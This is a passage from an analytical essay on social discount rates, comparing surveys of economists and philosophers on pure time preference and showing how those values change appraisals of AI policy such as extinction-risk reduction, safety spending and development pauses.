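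The comparison did not find a difference between the two professions, but with only 11 philosophers it could easily have missed one. The economists' recommended discount rates had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If philosophers vary as much, the average of 11 answers has a margin of error of about plus or minus one point. The philosophers' answers would then be consistent with a profession-wide average anywhere from 1.3% to 3.3%. A benefit of £100 a century from now is worth about £27 today at the lower rate and about £4 at the higher. If the two professions' averages really differed by half a point, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about one time in six.

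To show that economists and philosophers agree, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference between the two groups' answers counts as agreement. They would then need enough answers to show that the true difference is smaller than that. Only a few dozen philosophers work on discounting, so this may never be possible for a narrow margin.

For δ, the same test did find a difference (p = 0.043). This is modest evidence by itself, because Nesje and colleagues compared six quantities and about one comparison in twenty gives a result below 0.05 by chance. More persuasively, nine of the 14 philosophers who gave a δ answered exactly zero, compared with a quarter of the economists. The other five must have averaged about 2.5% for the philosophers' mean to reach 0.9%. So although the philosophers lean towards zero as a group, a minority of them discounted future welfare more steeply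 than most economists did.

### What a refusal means

Fourteen philosophers replied without giving any numbers, whereas 94% of the economists who took part gave figures. The philosophers' comments suggest quite different reasons for leaving them out.

Some respondents felt unqualified to answer. One feared that any figures would be "noise", and another could not forecast growth or interest rates. Others rejected the exercise. One wrote that the questions presupposed "a false and misleading way of thinking about long-term problems". Another would have preferred to show decision-makers several viewpoints and the practical consequences of each, instead of fixed numbers. A philosopher who did enter some figures doubted that agencies need a discount rate at all. In this philosopher's view, a government should ask whether it owes a benefit to later people and, if so, whether there is a cheaper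 way to provide it.

A respondent can also decline most of the questions and still have a firm view on δ. One philosopher, unsure how to complete the form, wrote, "I do not believe in pure time discounting at all." A survey that recorded only the discount rates respondents filled in would omit this clear answer to the moral question.

The share of philosophers who favour a δ of zero could be anywhere from 31% to 83%, because 15 of the 29 gave no δ. Nine are known to favour zero, so the share is 31% if none of the 15 would have chosen it and 83% if all of them would have. This range assumes that every philosopher has a δ to report.

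Economists who gave a number did not always have a settled view. One "did not want to be unkind, and so gave somewhat arbitrary answers". Another said the figures were picked up more or less at random from the literature. The online form did not accept blanks, so some economists typed 999 to mean they had no answer. Economists may have given more numbers than philosophers partly because they are used to such questions, and not because they were surer of the answers.

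One philosopher warned that a survey like this might produce "poorly informed agreement" and so lend undue support to economists' recommendations. The warning also applies to a survey of AI experts. Better instructions might help people who decline to answer because they find the question difficult, but would not help those who think no such number should exist.

### How different values produce the same rate

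The Ramsey rule shows how people who disagree about δ can end up with the same discount rate. Suppose that consumption per person grows at 1.7% a year, which was the economists' mean forecast. Their median values for δ and η then give

0.5% + 1 × 1.7% = 2.2%

For the philosophers, Nesje and colleagues used the ten people who gave both parameters. In this smaller group the median δ was 0.075% instead of zero, and the median η was 1.25. These give

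0.075% + 1.25 × 1.7% = 2.2%

The philosophers discount less than the economists for the passage of time and more for the expected wealth of later people. These two differences cancel out exactly only at a growth rate of 1.7%.

No philosopher held this pair of values. The median of ten answers is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth, so 0.075% lies between two people's views.

The economists' 2.2% is artificial too. When Drupp and colleagues applied the Ramsey rule to each economist's own answers, the median result was 3% and the mean almost 3.5%. The medians of separate parts need not add up to the median of the totals. Suppose three experts give δ values of 0%, 0% and 3%, and wealth effects of 1%, 3% and 1%. The median δ is 0% and the median wealth effect is 1%, which add up to 1%. But the experts' totals are 1%, 3% and 4%, with a median of 3%.

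Most economists did not follow the rule, and only 36 recommended the rate that their own parameters implied. One economist whose parameters implied 6% recommended 3% "for moral and political reasons", because future generations cannot vote. Others chose a lower rate than the formula gave because growth is uncertain, or because they expected natural goods to become scarcer and more valuable. Some chose a higher rate, arguing that public money could earn more elsewhere. Across the whole sample, economists whose δ was one percentage point higher recommended a discount rate only about a third of a point higher on average. A government can therefore infer very little about an economist's δ from a recommended rate of 2%.

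### Agreement on a policy

Two experts with different parameters might still want the same action. To test this for climate policy, Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into an updated version of DICE. The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. Under both, the best policy held warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

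However, the result depends on when one takes the median. Nesje and colleagues also ran the model separately for each expert and then took the median result, which was $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists, with warming of about 1.8°C. Changing the order of the calculation cut the estimated damage by almost half, whereas changing the profession altered it by only a few per cent under the first method and about a seventh under the second. Despite the close match between the professions, the philosophers disagreed among themselves. Only six of the ten gave values that kept warming below 2°C in 2100.

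Three philosophers with identical views, a δ of zero and an η of 2, produced the philosophers' middle result. They count all generations equally, yet their values give a much lower cost of carbon than the median economist's pair, even though that pair includes a positive δ. This is because the wealth effect grows with η, so equal concern for all generations does not by itself mean spending more on the future.

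This agreement on climate policy may not carry over to AI. The cancellation works only if the benefits are consumption and later people are richer. For an AI rule that prevents deaths, an appraisal that followed the Treasury's old model for health would leave out the wealth effect. Welfare a century from now would then be weighted at 93% of present welfare under the philosophers' rate of 0.075% and 61% under the economists' rate of 0.5%.

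### Different reasons, and different meanings of δ

Economists and philosophers both criticised the Ramsey rule but usually proposed different changes. Economists tended to suggest refinements, such as allowing for uncertain growth or for goods that money cannot replace. Philosophers more often wanted to add rights, duties or limits on the damage one generation may do to another. Some economists shared the philosophers' concerns, and one proposed setting physical limits first and using discounting only to choose among the options within them.

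The disagreement over whether to use ethics or market rates was milder than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggested. About 80% of the economists surveyed gave some weight to both. Only 5% would have relied entirely on market returns, and none of the philosophers would have.

A bigger problem for anyone using the figures is that respondents meant different things by δ. One philosopher added up the yearly chances of events that would make climate policy pointless and got roughly 0.15%. These events included human extinction, but also people leaving the Earth or sheltering from the climate under domes. An economist suggested 0.2% to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Both figures are forecasts rather than judgments about fairness. Another philosopher reported a third kind of figure, the rate implied by people's behaviour.

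One economist left δ blank because the answer depended on whose point of view to take. In this economist's view, δ should be close to zero from an ethical standpoint, but a government that cared mainly about its own years in office might use something like 20% a year. Part of the spread between 0% and 8% may therefore come from people answering different questions. Clearer wording could remove that part, but not the moral dispute about δ itself.

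Several philosophers also rejected the idea that one constant δ could be right for every effect:

- One would use 0% for wrongful harm to future generations and 3% for everything else. Applied to AI, this could mean discounting the later benefits of faster development, but not the later injuries that a reckless developer causes.
- Another would allow pure time preference for benefits to people who are better off than we are, but not for benefits to people who are worse off.
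- A third thought it acceptable to favour those "nearer and dearer to us", with a δ that falls to almost zero over a few generations.
- A fourth would discount steeply at first but never by more than some maximum, such as 99.99%. At 5% a year the weight on future welfare would reach this floor of 0.01% after about 190 years and stay there. Most distant effects would then hardly count, but preventing extinction would still have enormous value, because so many years of human life would follow.

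Some respondents doubted that experts should supply the rate. One economist did not think that an academic's value judgments "should play any larger role than anyone else's opinion". A philosopher proposed that experts, officials and members of the public work out a rate together and then submit it to public consultation.

### Two later surveys

Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng surveyed a much broader group in early 2021 for *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (2022). They emailed 5,392 economists from the top tenth of a research ranking, and 663 completed the questionnaire. Most respondents were not specialists, and the group rated its familiarity with social discounting at about 4 out of 10 on average.

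On the main question, almost three quarters of respondents said that a government should adjust its discount rate to the risk of each project, although nearly every government used a single standard rate. Their answer follows from the idea behind η, that an extra pound matters more to people when they are poorer. A railway brings its largest benefits when the economy is booming. Extra hospital capacity is most valuable in a pandemic, when the economy is doing badly, so it works like insurance and should have a lower discount rate than the railway.

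The economists who favoured adjusting discount rates for a project's risk made surprisingly small adjustments. On average they recommended 3.4% for railways, 2.8% for health care, and 2.3% both for climate damage and for benefits that were certain to arrive. The gap between railways and health care was about 0.6 percentage points, but Gollier and colleagues calculate that it should be 4.6 points in an illustration that uses a moderate price for risk. They offer several possible explanations, including uncertainty about how risky each project is and a preference for health and climate policies. Some AI safety measures would pay off mainly in a disaster, but the survey did not ask about them.

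Gollier and colleagues did not ask for δ either, but their results show that economists arrive at a rate of about 2% for many different reasons. Among the 182 economists who wanted a single rate for all projects, the median for benefits ten years away was again 2%. Of this group, 34% based their rate on the average cost of capital in the economy, 29% on the government's borrowing costs and only 14% on the Ramsey rule. Those who did not use the Ramsey rule could choose a rate without deciding how much the welfare of later generations should count.

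The most recent figures for δ come from the British review. In January 2026 Freeman and Groom, who had also worked on the 2014 survey and the survey of philosophers, launched an online questionnaire that was open to anyone. They advertised it through universities, professional societies and social media, and invited a few academic experts directly. Sixty-eight people gave a value for δ, and the median was again 0.5%. Among the nine invited experts who answered, the median was 0.1%.

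The experts combined their lower δ with a higher elasticity (η), a median of 1.4 compared with 1 for the whole sample. Both groups had a median forecast of 1% for yearly growth over the next century. The Ramsey rule therefore gives 0.1% + 1.4 × 1% = 1.5% for the experts and 0.5% + 1 × 1% = 1.5% for the whole sample. Nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the comparison between philosophers and economists showed the same pattern at a different growth rate, with a lower δ and a higher η producing the same total.

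The median of 0.5% supports the 2014 result less than it appears to, because the questionnaire showed respondents the official values before asking for their own. Two thirds of respondents said these values were no longer right, yet the medians for δ and the elasticity were exactly the official 0.5% and 1. Freeman and Groom see no contradiction, since respondents disagreed about which values to change and many gave answers close to the existing ones. But people who are unsure of a number also tend to answer close to one they have just seen. A survey of AI experts could reduce this problem by asking for δ before showing any official figure.

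## What the disagreement does to the appraisal of AI policy

The economists' and philosophers' median values lead to the same discount rate only when consumption per person grows by about 1.7% a year. Officials who appraise a railway can usually assume such growth, so they may never need to know which values lie behind a rate of 2%. But advanced AI could make growth much faster, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. In either case the two sets of values give different results, although for many AI policies something other than δ then matters more.

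### If AI changes growth

The table keeps both groups at their median values (δ = 0.5% and η = 1 for the economists, δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25 for the philosophers) and changes only growth. Nobody asked the respondents about these growth rates, so the table is an illustration. It assumes that growth is constant, everyone shares in it, and η stays the same however rich people become. The last two columns give today's value of £100 of consumption thirty years from now.

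| Yearly growth per person | Discount rate, economists | Discount rate, philosophers | £100 in 30 years, economists | £100 in 30 years, philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | −0.5% | −1.2% | £116 | £143 |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.075% | £86 | £98 |
| 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | £52 | £52 |
| 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% | £41 | £39 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 12.6% | £5 | £3 |

The philosophers' values give later consumption more weight than the economists' do if growth is below 1.7%, and less if it is above. So if AI made later generations very rich, the philosophers would spend less than the economists on raising those generations' incomes because of their higher η, even though they have more concern for later generations as such.

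At 10% growth, both groups' values also imply discount rates far above 2%, because their agreement on 2% depended partly on a shared assumption about future growth. A government that kept a 2% rate would value £100 in thirty years at £55, more than ten times what either pair implies.

Most forecasters expect growth far below 10%. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% in typical long-run forecasts. GDP also rises with population, so growth per person would probably be a little slower. At those growth rates the two discount rates differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the agreement still holds.

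It would not hold in the scenarios some economists use for much more powerful AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume growth of 20% to 30% a year once machines do all economically valuable work, because output could then expand as fast as computing hardware. This assumption depends on full automation and is not a forecast for the next decade. Average growth can also mislead. If the owners of the hardware received nearly all the gains and other people's incomes stood still, the zero-growth row would be the better guide to benefits for everyone else.

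### The value of a whole future

The benefit of a measure that prevents extinction is welfare itself, so the wealth effect no longer offsets the difference in δ. On the total view, with constant population and welfare, the whole future is worth 1/δ years of present welfare. That is 1,333 years at the philosophers' δ of 0.075%, almost seven times the 200 years at the economists' median.

Suppose an AI safety measure lowers everyone's welfare by 1% for one year. At the philosophers' value, it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 133,000. The threshold is 1 in 20,000 at the economists' median and about 1 in 9,100 at their mean. An official who applied the popular 2% rate directly to welfare would value the whole future at only 50 years of welfare, which puts the threshold at 1 in 5,000.

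At δ = 0 the sum has no limit. Any reduction in the risk, however small, then justifies any finite cost, and the appraisal can no longer rank one safety measure above another. This is a practical problem, since zero was the most common answer in both professions. One solution is to allow for other hazards that could end humanity anyway. A constant yearly hazard adds to δ, so the future is worth roughly 1/(δ + hazard):

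| Yearly hazard from other causes | δ = 0 | δ = 0.075% | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1,333 | 200 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 571 | 167 | 83 |
| 1% | 100 | 93 | 67 | 48 |

The dispute about δ matters less when the world is more dangerous for other reasons. With a hazard of 1% a year, an economist at the median and a philosopher who favours zero differ by a factor of only 1.5. A fixed horizon has a similar effect. If officials stop counting after a century, the four values of δ give 100, 96, 79 and 60 years. The choice of horizon, which may look technical, can remove most of a moral disagreement before anyone has discussed it.

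### The hazard inside the discount rate

The catastrophe component, L, is meant to represent hazards such as catastrophic AI. But a measure against catastrophic AI is supposed to lower L, so fixing L in advance assumes part of the result that the appraisal is meant to estimate.

Suppose δ is 0.5% and the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, so the future is worth 67 years of present welfare. If a safety regime permanently halves the chance of extinction, the future is worth 1/(0.5% + 0.5%) = 100 years, a gain of 33. An official who counts the reduced risk as a benefit but leaves L, the discount rate's allowance for extinction, at 1% will find a smaller gain. Each year, the regime removes half a percentage point of risk to a future worth 67 years, which is a gain of a third of a year. Discounted at 1.5%, those yearly gains add up to 22. An official who records the risk only in the discount rate,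 and keeps that rate at 1.5%, will find no benefit.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that believing extinction is more likely discourages people from preventing it. In their model, people discount the future only because they might not live to see it. A selfish person discounts equally for the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves still discounts for the full risk of extinction, but not for the risk of dying alone, as long as births in their family replace deaths and the family line continues. When people think extinction is more likely, they therefore become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in their own safety.

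This works for investments that leave the risk unchanged. There is less reason to build a railway for 2126 if people may not be there to use it. But Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk, and AI safety policy consists of such measures. A higher risk can strengthen the case for them. At δ = 0.5%, halving a yearly risk of 1% gains 33 years of welfare, whereas halving a risk of 0.1% gains 15. Their argument is therefore mainly a warning about safety measures that people do not expect to lower the risk.

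A weaker form of the paradox remains even for effective measures. Eliminating a single 1% chance of extinction from AI is worth about 1.7 years of welfare if other hazards are 0.1% a year, but only 0.7 years if they are 1%. These figures assume that the other hazards stay constant. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites the idea of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity might pass through before it can afford enough protection. If the danger later falls, an L based on today's risk undervalues the safer centuries that follow.

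Growiec and Prettner's later paper suggests that a background hazard can go into the discount rate as long as the decision about AI leaves it unchanged. The risk of an asteroid impact usually meets that condition. The risk of a pandemic may not, since AI could help people design vaccines or pathogens. If it doesn't, officials would have to estimate the risk with and without the policy and count the difference as a benefit.

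### Safety spending that helps people alive today

Some of this spending may be worthwhile even if later generations are given no weight. Jones values a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

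His model has a single extinction risk of 1%, which arrives after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People discount their own future by 1% a year, and η is 2. The best level of spending satisfies

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious round numbers, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. In the full model, where effectiveness depends on how much people spend, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if future generations get no weight. It rises to 29.5% when Jones adds one future population as large as the present one.

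The inputs are very uncertain, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. Without future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. With one future population, it averaged 18.4% and was zero in 15.0%. In this model, extra concern for the future can only strengthen the case for safety, so in about 18% of the simulations, whether to spend anything at all depended on the weight given to later people.

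Jones does not use the surveyed values of δ, but they can go into his equation. For the following illustration, assume a total view, a constant population and no other hazards. Each future year of life is worth 4.5 times yearly consumption, as in his baseline, and the other inputs also stay the same. The best yearly spending, as a share of GDP, is then:

| One-off extinction risk | No weight on future generations | δ = 0.5% | δ = 0.075% |
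|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 36% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 12% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

At a risk of 1%, δ determines how large the budget should be but not whether there should be one. Actual spending is far below all of these levels. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and although the field has grown since, the first extra billions would be justified across the whole top row. At 0.1%, whether to spend anything depends on whether future generations count at all. The difference between the median economist and the median philosopher decides whether to spend anything only at 0.01%.

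A tenfold change in the risk changes the answer about as much as replacing one profession's δ with the other's. Estimates of the risk vary far more than that, with those Growiec and Prettner collect for AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. A better forecast of the risk could therefore help an official decide on safety spending more than a more precise δ would.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari questions whether human extinction is really equivalent to the death of every individual, as the model's calculation without future generations assumes. He also points out that people may respond differently to a known 1% risk and to a risk that nobody can estimate. His most practical objection is that safety can't always be bought separately, because most proposals for reducing existential risk also affect how AI develops.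 Jones's spending figures apply best to research, testing and security that don't change the pace of development, and less well to a rule that delays AI, which may also delay its benefits.

### Growth against survival

Jones's earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), includes those benefits, and in its simplest form δ makes no difference. A society can run an AI for as many years as it likes, and each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. All the gains and risks arrive at once, and if people survive, they consume at the new level forever. A lower discount rate increases the value of the lives at stake and of the extra consumption in the same proportion, so it cancels out. Society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States, a year of life is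 currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

How long society runs the AI depends on η. At η = 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, so society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2, it stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance. Jones did not test the philosophers' median of 1.25, but his formula gives about 13 years and a 13% chance. Two groups whose values produce the same 2.2% discount rate would therefore accept very different chances of extinction entirely because they disagree about η.

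That comparison needs some caution because the respondents gave η as part of a formula for discounting, and someone's view of inequality between generations may not match their willingness to accept risks to human survival. Growiec and Prettner express the same reservation about their own model, which also uses one parameter for both.

In a richer version, Jones spreads consumption over time, so the discount rate does matter. Lowering it can either raise or lower the extinction risk that society should accept. Suppose AI would bring unlimited consumption immediately, η is 2, and death rates stay the same. Society should then accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1% at Jones's standard discount rate, but only 3.1% at a much lower rate. Giving the future more weight makes society more cautious in this case, because extinction would prevent a long series of decent lives, and extra riches would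 add little to each of them.

But if AI also halves death rates, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a patient society puts a very high value on longer lives for every later generation. The birth rate stays the same in this version, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. Jones gives a second example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling life expectancy doubles the population and a total utilitarian would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Both examples count additional people as a benefit, so someone who rejects the total view can have the same δ and refuse the gamble.

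The timing of the catastrophe also affects how much discounting matters. In their 2026 paper, Growiec and Prettner compare a world without advanced AI to one in which AI raises growth to 30% a year. In one scenario extinction is certain but comes later, and they calculate the earliest date that would still make AI worthwhile. In another it may happen immediately, and they calculate the highest acceptable chance. With η = 1.5, they find:

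| Discount rate on welfare | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years from now | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 5% | 118 years | 0.28% |

The discount rate changes the acceptable date of a delayed extinction by thousands of years, but it affects the acceptable chance of immediate extinction much less than η does. At a 3% discount rate, lowering η from 1.5 to 1 raises that chance from 0.28% to 45%.

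Even the 0.28% figure depends more on the value assigned to being alive than on δ. A model needs such a value to compare living with not existing. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, in line with official American practice. Growiec and Prettner instead set welfare to zero at subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which at η = 1.5 makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times yearly consumption. Replacing that value with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%.

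The value of being alive is the constant in U, which the Ramsey rule does not determine, so the surveys of economists and philosophers did not cover it. Unlike δ, this constant can change the acceptable risk by a factor of more than fifty in this example.

### Waiting for safer AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines what follows if only people alive today count. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure. In his simplest case, if a successful AI gave people another 400 years instead of 40, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 90%. His fuller models add progress in safety, discounting, quality of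 life and diminishing returns to longer life, and he still finds that high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tests, he favours reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Critics object that governments do not ignore later generations. They plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years and set climate rules with benefits many decades away. The British δ of 0.5% gives welfare a century from now three fifths of its full weight. But governments also spend far more on their present citizens and leave debts to later ones, so they do not treat all generations equally. Nuclear waste rules protect people who are expected to exist anyway, so they are weak evidence of how much a government would pay to ensure that later people exist.

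In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise the risk to humanity's future, and that a full judgment of the policy would have to include other factors. An appraiser can use his paper as one end of a range, because it shows what happens when the weight on later generations is zero.

The case for a pause depends on δ. Suppose AI would greatly extend people's lives, the current chance of catastrophe is small, and a one-year pause would reduce it. In Jones's model, about 1% of people die each year, and anyone who dies during the pause misses the benefit. For people alive today, the pause is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point.

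On the total view, other people take the place of those who die, and the pause mainly delays the whole future after AI by a year, which loses a fraction δ of that future's value. To be justified, the pause then has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.5 percentage points at the economists' median δ, 0.075 at the philosophers' median, and 1.1 at the economists' mean. At the mean, counting all future generations justifies no more delay than counting only the living does. These thresholds leave out people's welfare during the year of waiting, which would favour the pause slightly, and other hazards to humanity, which would count against it.

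Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a fuller model. In it, AI would raise growth to 30%, and a six-month pause delays that growth but lowers the yearly extinction risk of running AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increases welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. Otherwise, the welfare lost through delay exceeds the gain from extra safety.

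### Which AI policies depend on δ

Many AI policies hardly depend on δ because their benefits arrive soon. Tests of medical software and rules against AI-assisted fraud, for example, mostly protect people within a few years. Over such a short time, the surveyed medians and means of δ all give welfare nearly its full weight. If the benefits clearly exceed the costs, choosing a different one of these values will not reverse the result. The case for safety spending against a substantial risk of extinction also hardly depends on δ, as Jones's baseline shows. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on catastrophic risks.

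δ has the most influence when the harm is slow and lasts a long time. Imagine a rule that prevents governments from locking a biased AI system into their courts. Suppose the system would do little damage for fifty years and then the same amount every year for a century. Preventing that damage is worth 93 times one year's harm at a δ of 0.075%, 61 times at 0.5%, and 35 times at 1.1%. If the rule costs the equivalent of 50 years of harm today, it passes at both medians and fails at the economists' mean. If it costs 75, only the philosophers' value supports it. Here the surveys of δ are directly relevant, because the policy affects how well people live and not whether they exist.

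The appraisal of proposals to slow the most advanced AI may depend far more on how they affect the risk of catastrophe than on δ. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish no more than twelve months behind its original schedule. The example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17 of the 30 available months to make its final model safe enough. If that research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

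One policy that does meet them leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Reducing that chance from 75% to 8% would justify a year's delay at any surveyed value of δ, and for people alive today as well. An official would learn more from measuring how quickly safety research reduces danger, which Gan says nobody has done.

In other cases, the result depends on population ethics. Suppose a government considers building a refuge where 500 people could survive a pandemic engineered with AI, and then rebuild. If only present people count, the refuge saves at most 500 lives, worth $5 billion at the American value of a statistical life, before multiplying by the small chance that the refuge will be needed. On the total view, it could preserve a future worth up to 200 years of humanity's present welfare at the economists' median δ, or 1,333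 years at the philosophers'. Either future is worth so much more than $5 billion that the two appraisals would still differ greatly if everyone agreed on δ.

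## Ways of combining experts who disagree

A survey on δ produces many answers, but most appraisals need a single number, so officials need a pooling rule to combine them. Over long periods, the rules give such different results that choosing one means taking a position on how much future people count.

### One panel and four weights

In an imaginary panel of 100 experts, 65 think δ should be 0% and 35 think it should be 3.15%. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *We must discount, but how much?* gives these two figures as a close approximation of the economists' answers to Drupp and colleagues. The panel has the same mean as the survey, 1.1%, and almost the same spread. The approximation is poor at the median, which is 0% for the panel and was 0.5% for the survey.

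Officials could take the mean or median of the experts' discount rates. They could also average the discount factors, meaning the share of its value that welfare keeps after 100 years, which is 100% for the 65 experts and 4.5% for the other 35. Or they could average the number of healthy years in 2126 that each expert considers worth one today. That number is 1 for the 65 and about 22 for the 35, so the average is 8.4, and a healthy year in 2126 is worth 1/8.4 of one today.

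| Pooling rule | Weight on welfare in 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the rates (1.1%) | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| Median of the real survey (0.5%) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Average the discount factors | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Average the numbers of later years | 0.12 | 0.0000005 |

The last two rows use the same judgments, since an expert who values a later year at 0.045 of a present one must also think that about 22 later years equal one now. But averaging the factors treats a year of life today as equally valuable to every expert, while averaging the numbers of later years does the same for a year of life in 2126.

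A version of this problem arises in economics when interest rates are uncertain, because two seemingly symmetric methods give opposite results. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, showed that the two methods agree if people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value. This favours averaging discount factors when people are unsure about interest rates, but it doesn't settle what to do when they disagree about fairness.

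The rules also differ in how much influence they give one expert. If one of the 35 raises her answer from 3.15% to 20%, the average rate rises to 1.27%, and the weight on welfare in 2126 drops from 0.33 to 0.28. The averaged factor hardly changes, because her own factor was already close to zero, and the median doesn't change. Averaging rates therefore rewards exaggeration, mostly by experts who want a high δ, since few people would give a rate far below zero.

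These differences can change the result of an AI appraisal. The benefit of the rule against locking a biased AI system into the courts is worth 67 times one year's harm with averaged factors, 61 times at the survey median and 35 times at the average rate. If the rule costs 65 times one year's harm, it passes only with averaged factors.

### Gamma discounting

Averaging discount factors became influential through Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, who applied it to his survey of economists. He turned each economist's rate into a discount factor for every future year, averaged the factors, and then worked out which single rate would produce the average. The answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, and this gave him a short formula:

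average factor after t years = (b / (b + t))^a

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, estimate a at 2.54 and b at 63.08 from his data. The resulting discount rate is 4.0% for a benefit one year away, 3.3% for thirty years, 2.4% for a hundred and 1.3% for four hundred. On this schedule, £100 in a century is worth about £9 today, compared with about £2 at a constant 4%.

The imaginary panel shows why the rate falls even though every economist gave a constant one. Over the first year, both camps affect the pooled rate, which is about 1.1%. By the hundredth year, the 35 experts' factor has shrunk so far that it contributes less than two of the average's 67 percentage points. Further shrinkage can barely lower the average, and the other 65 experts never reduce their weight, so the average almost stops falling. The equivalent constant rate is 0.65% over fifty years, 0.41%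 over a hundred and 0.09% over five hundred.

The pooled rate declines more steeply when experts disagree more. Freeman and Groom compare two pairs of experts, each with answers averaging 4%. The pooled rate over a century is 3.6% if the answers are 3% and 5%, but 1.7% if they are 1% and 7%.

When experts' discount factors are averaged, the lowest discount rate dominates in the long run. If one expert in a hundred recommends a rate of zero and the other 99 recommend 3.15%, then after about 150 years she contributes more to the average than all the others combined, and from then on it barely falls. The weight on the distant future still settles at only 0.01, because she is one expert in a hundred.

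By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments recommended lower rates for longer horizons, and Weitzman's study had helped to persuade them. But Gollier (2016) argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that nothing in the standard theory of welfare under uncertainty supports the method in general. Freeman and Groom mention one possible justification, in which the experts trade with one another. Impatient experts consume early, so the patient ones determine prices in the distant future. This produces Weitzman's formula only if each expert's wealth multiplied by δ is the same. An expert with a δ of 0.1% would need more than thirty times the wealth of one with 3.15%, and an expert with a δ of zero could not take part.

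### Forecasts and moral judgments

Freeman and Groom point out that Weitzman's respondents could have read his question as asking for an ethical judgment or for a forecast of market rates, and that these two kinds of answer need to be combined in different ways.

If the answers are forecasts of one true value, the experts' errors partly cancel out, and a larger panel gives a more reliable average. The remaining uncertainty depends on the number of independent experts, n:

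pooled rate over t years = average answer − ½ × variance × t / n

If experts' answers about the discount rate are moral judgments, asking more experts measures their disagreement more accurately but does not reduce it. The discount rate can therefore fall as steeply as Weitzman found.

Experts often rely on the same evidence, so Freeman and Groom suppose that Weitzman's economists provided only as much information as twelve independent forecasters. Even then, the discount rate for 400 years is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. If the economists' answers are forecasts, the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon is about $5, and the present value of the cost of dismantling Britain's next generation of nuclear power stations is £4.9 billion. If the answers are moral judgments, the figures are $16 and £13.4 billion.

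If we apply the forecasting formula to the panel's answers on δ and treat the twelve experts as independent, the weight in a hundred years is 0.36 instead of 0.67. But these answers don't look like forecasts, because noisy estimates of a single quantity usually cluster around it. Nobody on the imaginary panel is within a percentage point of the average, and the most common answer in the real survey was zero.

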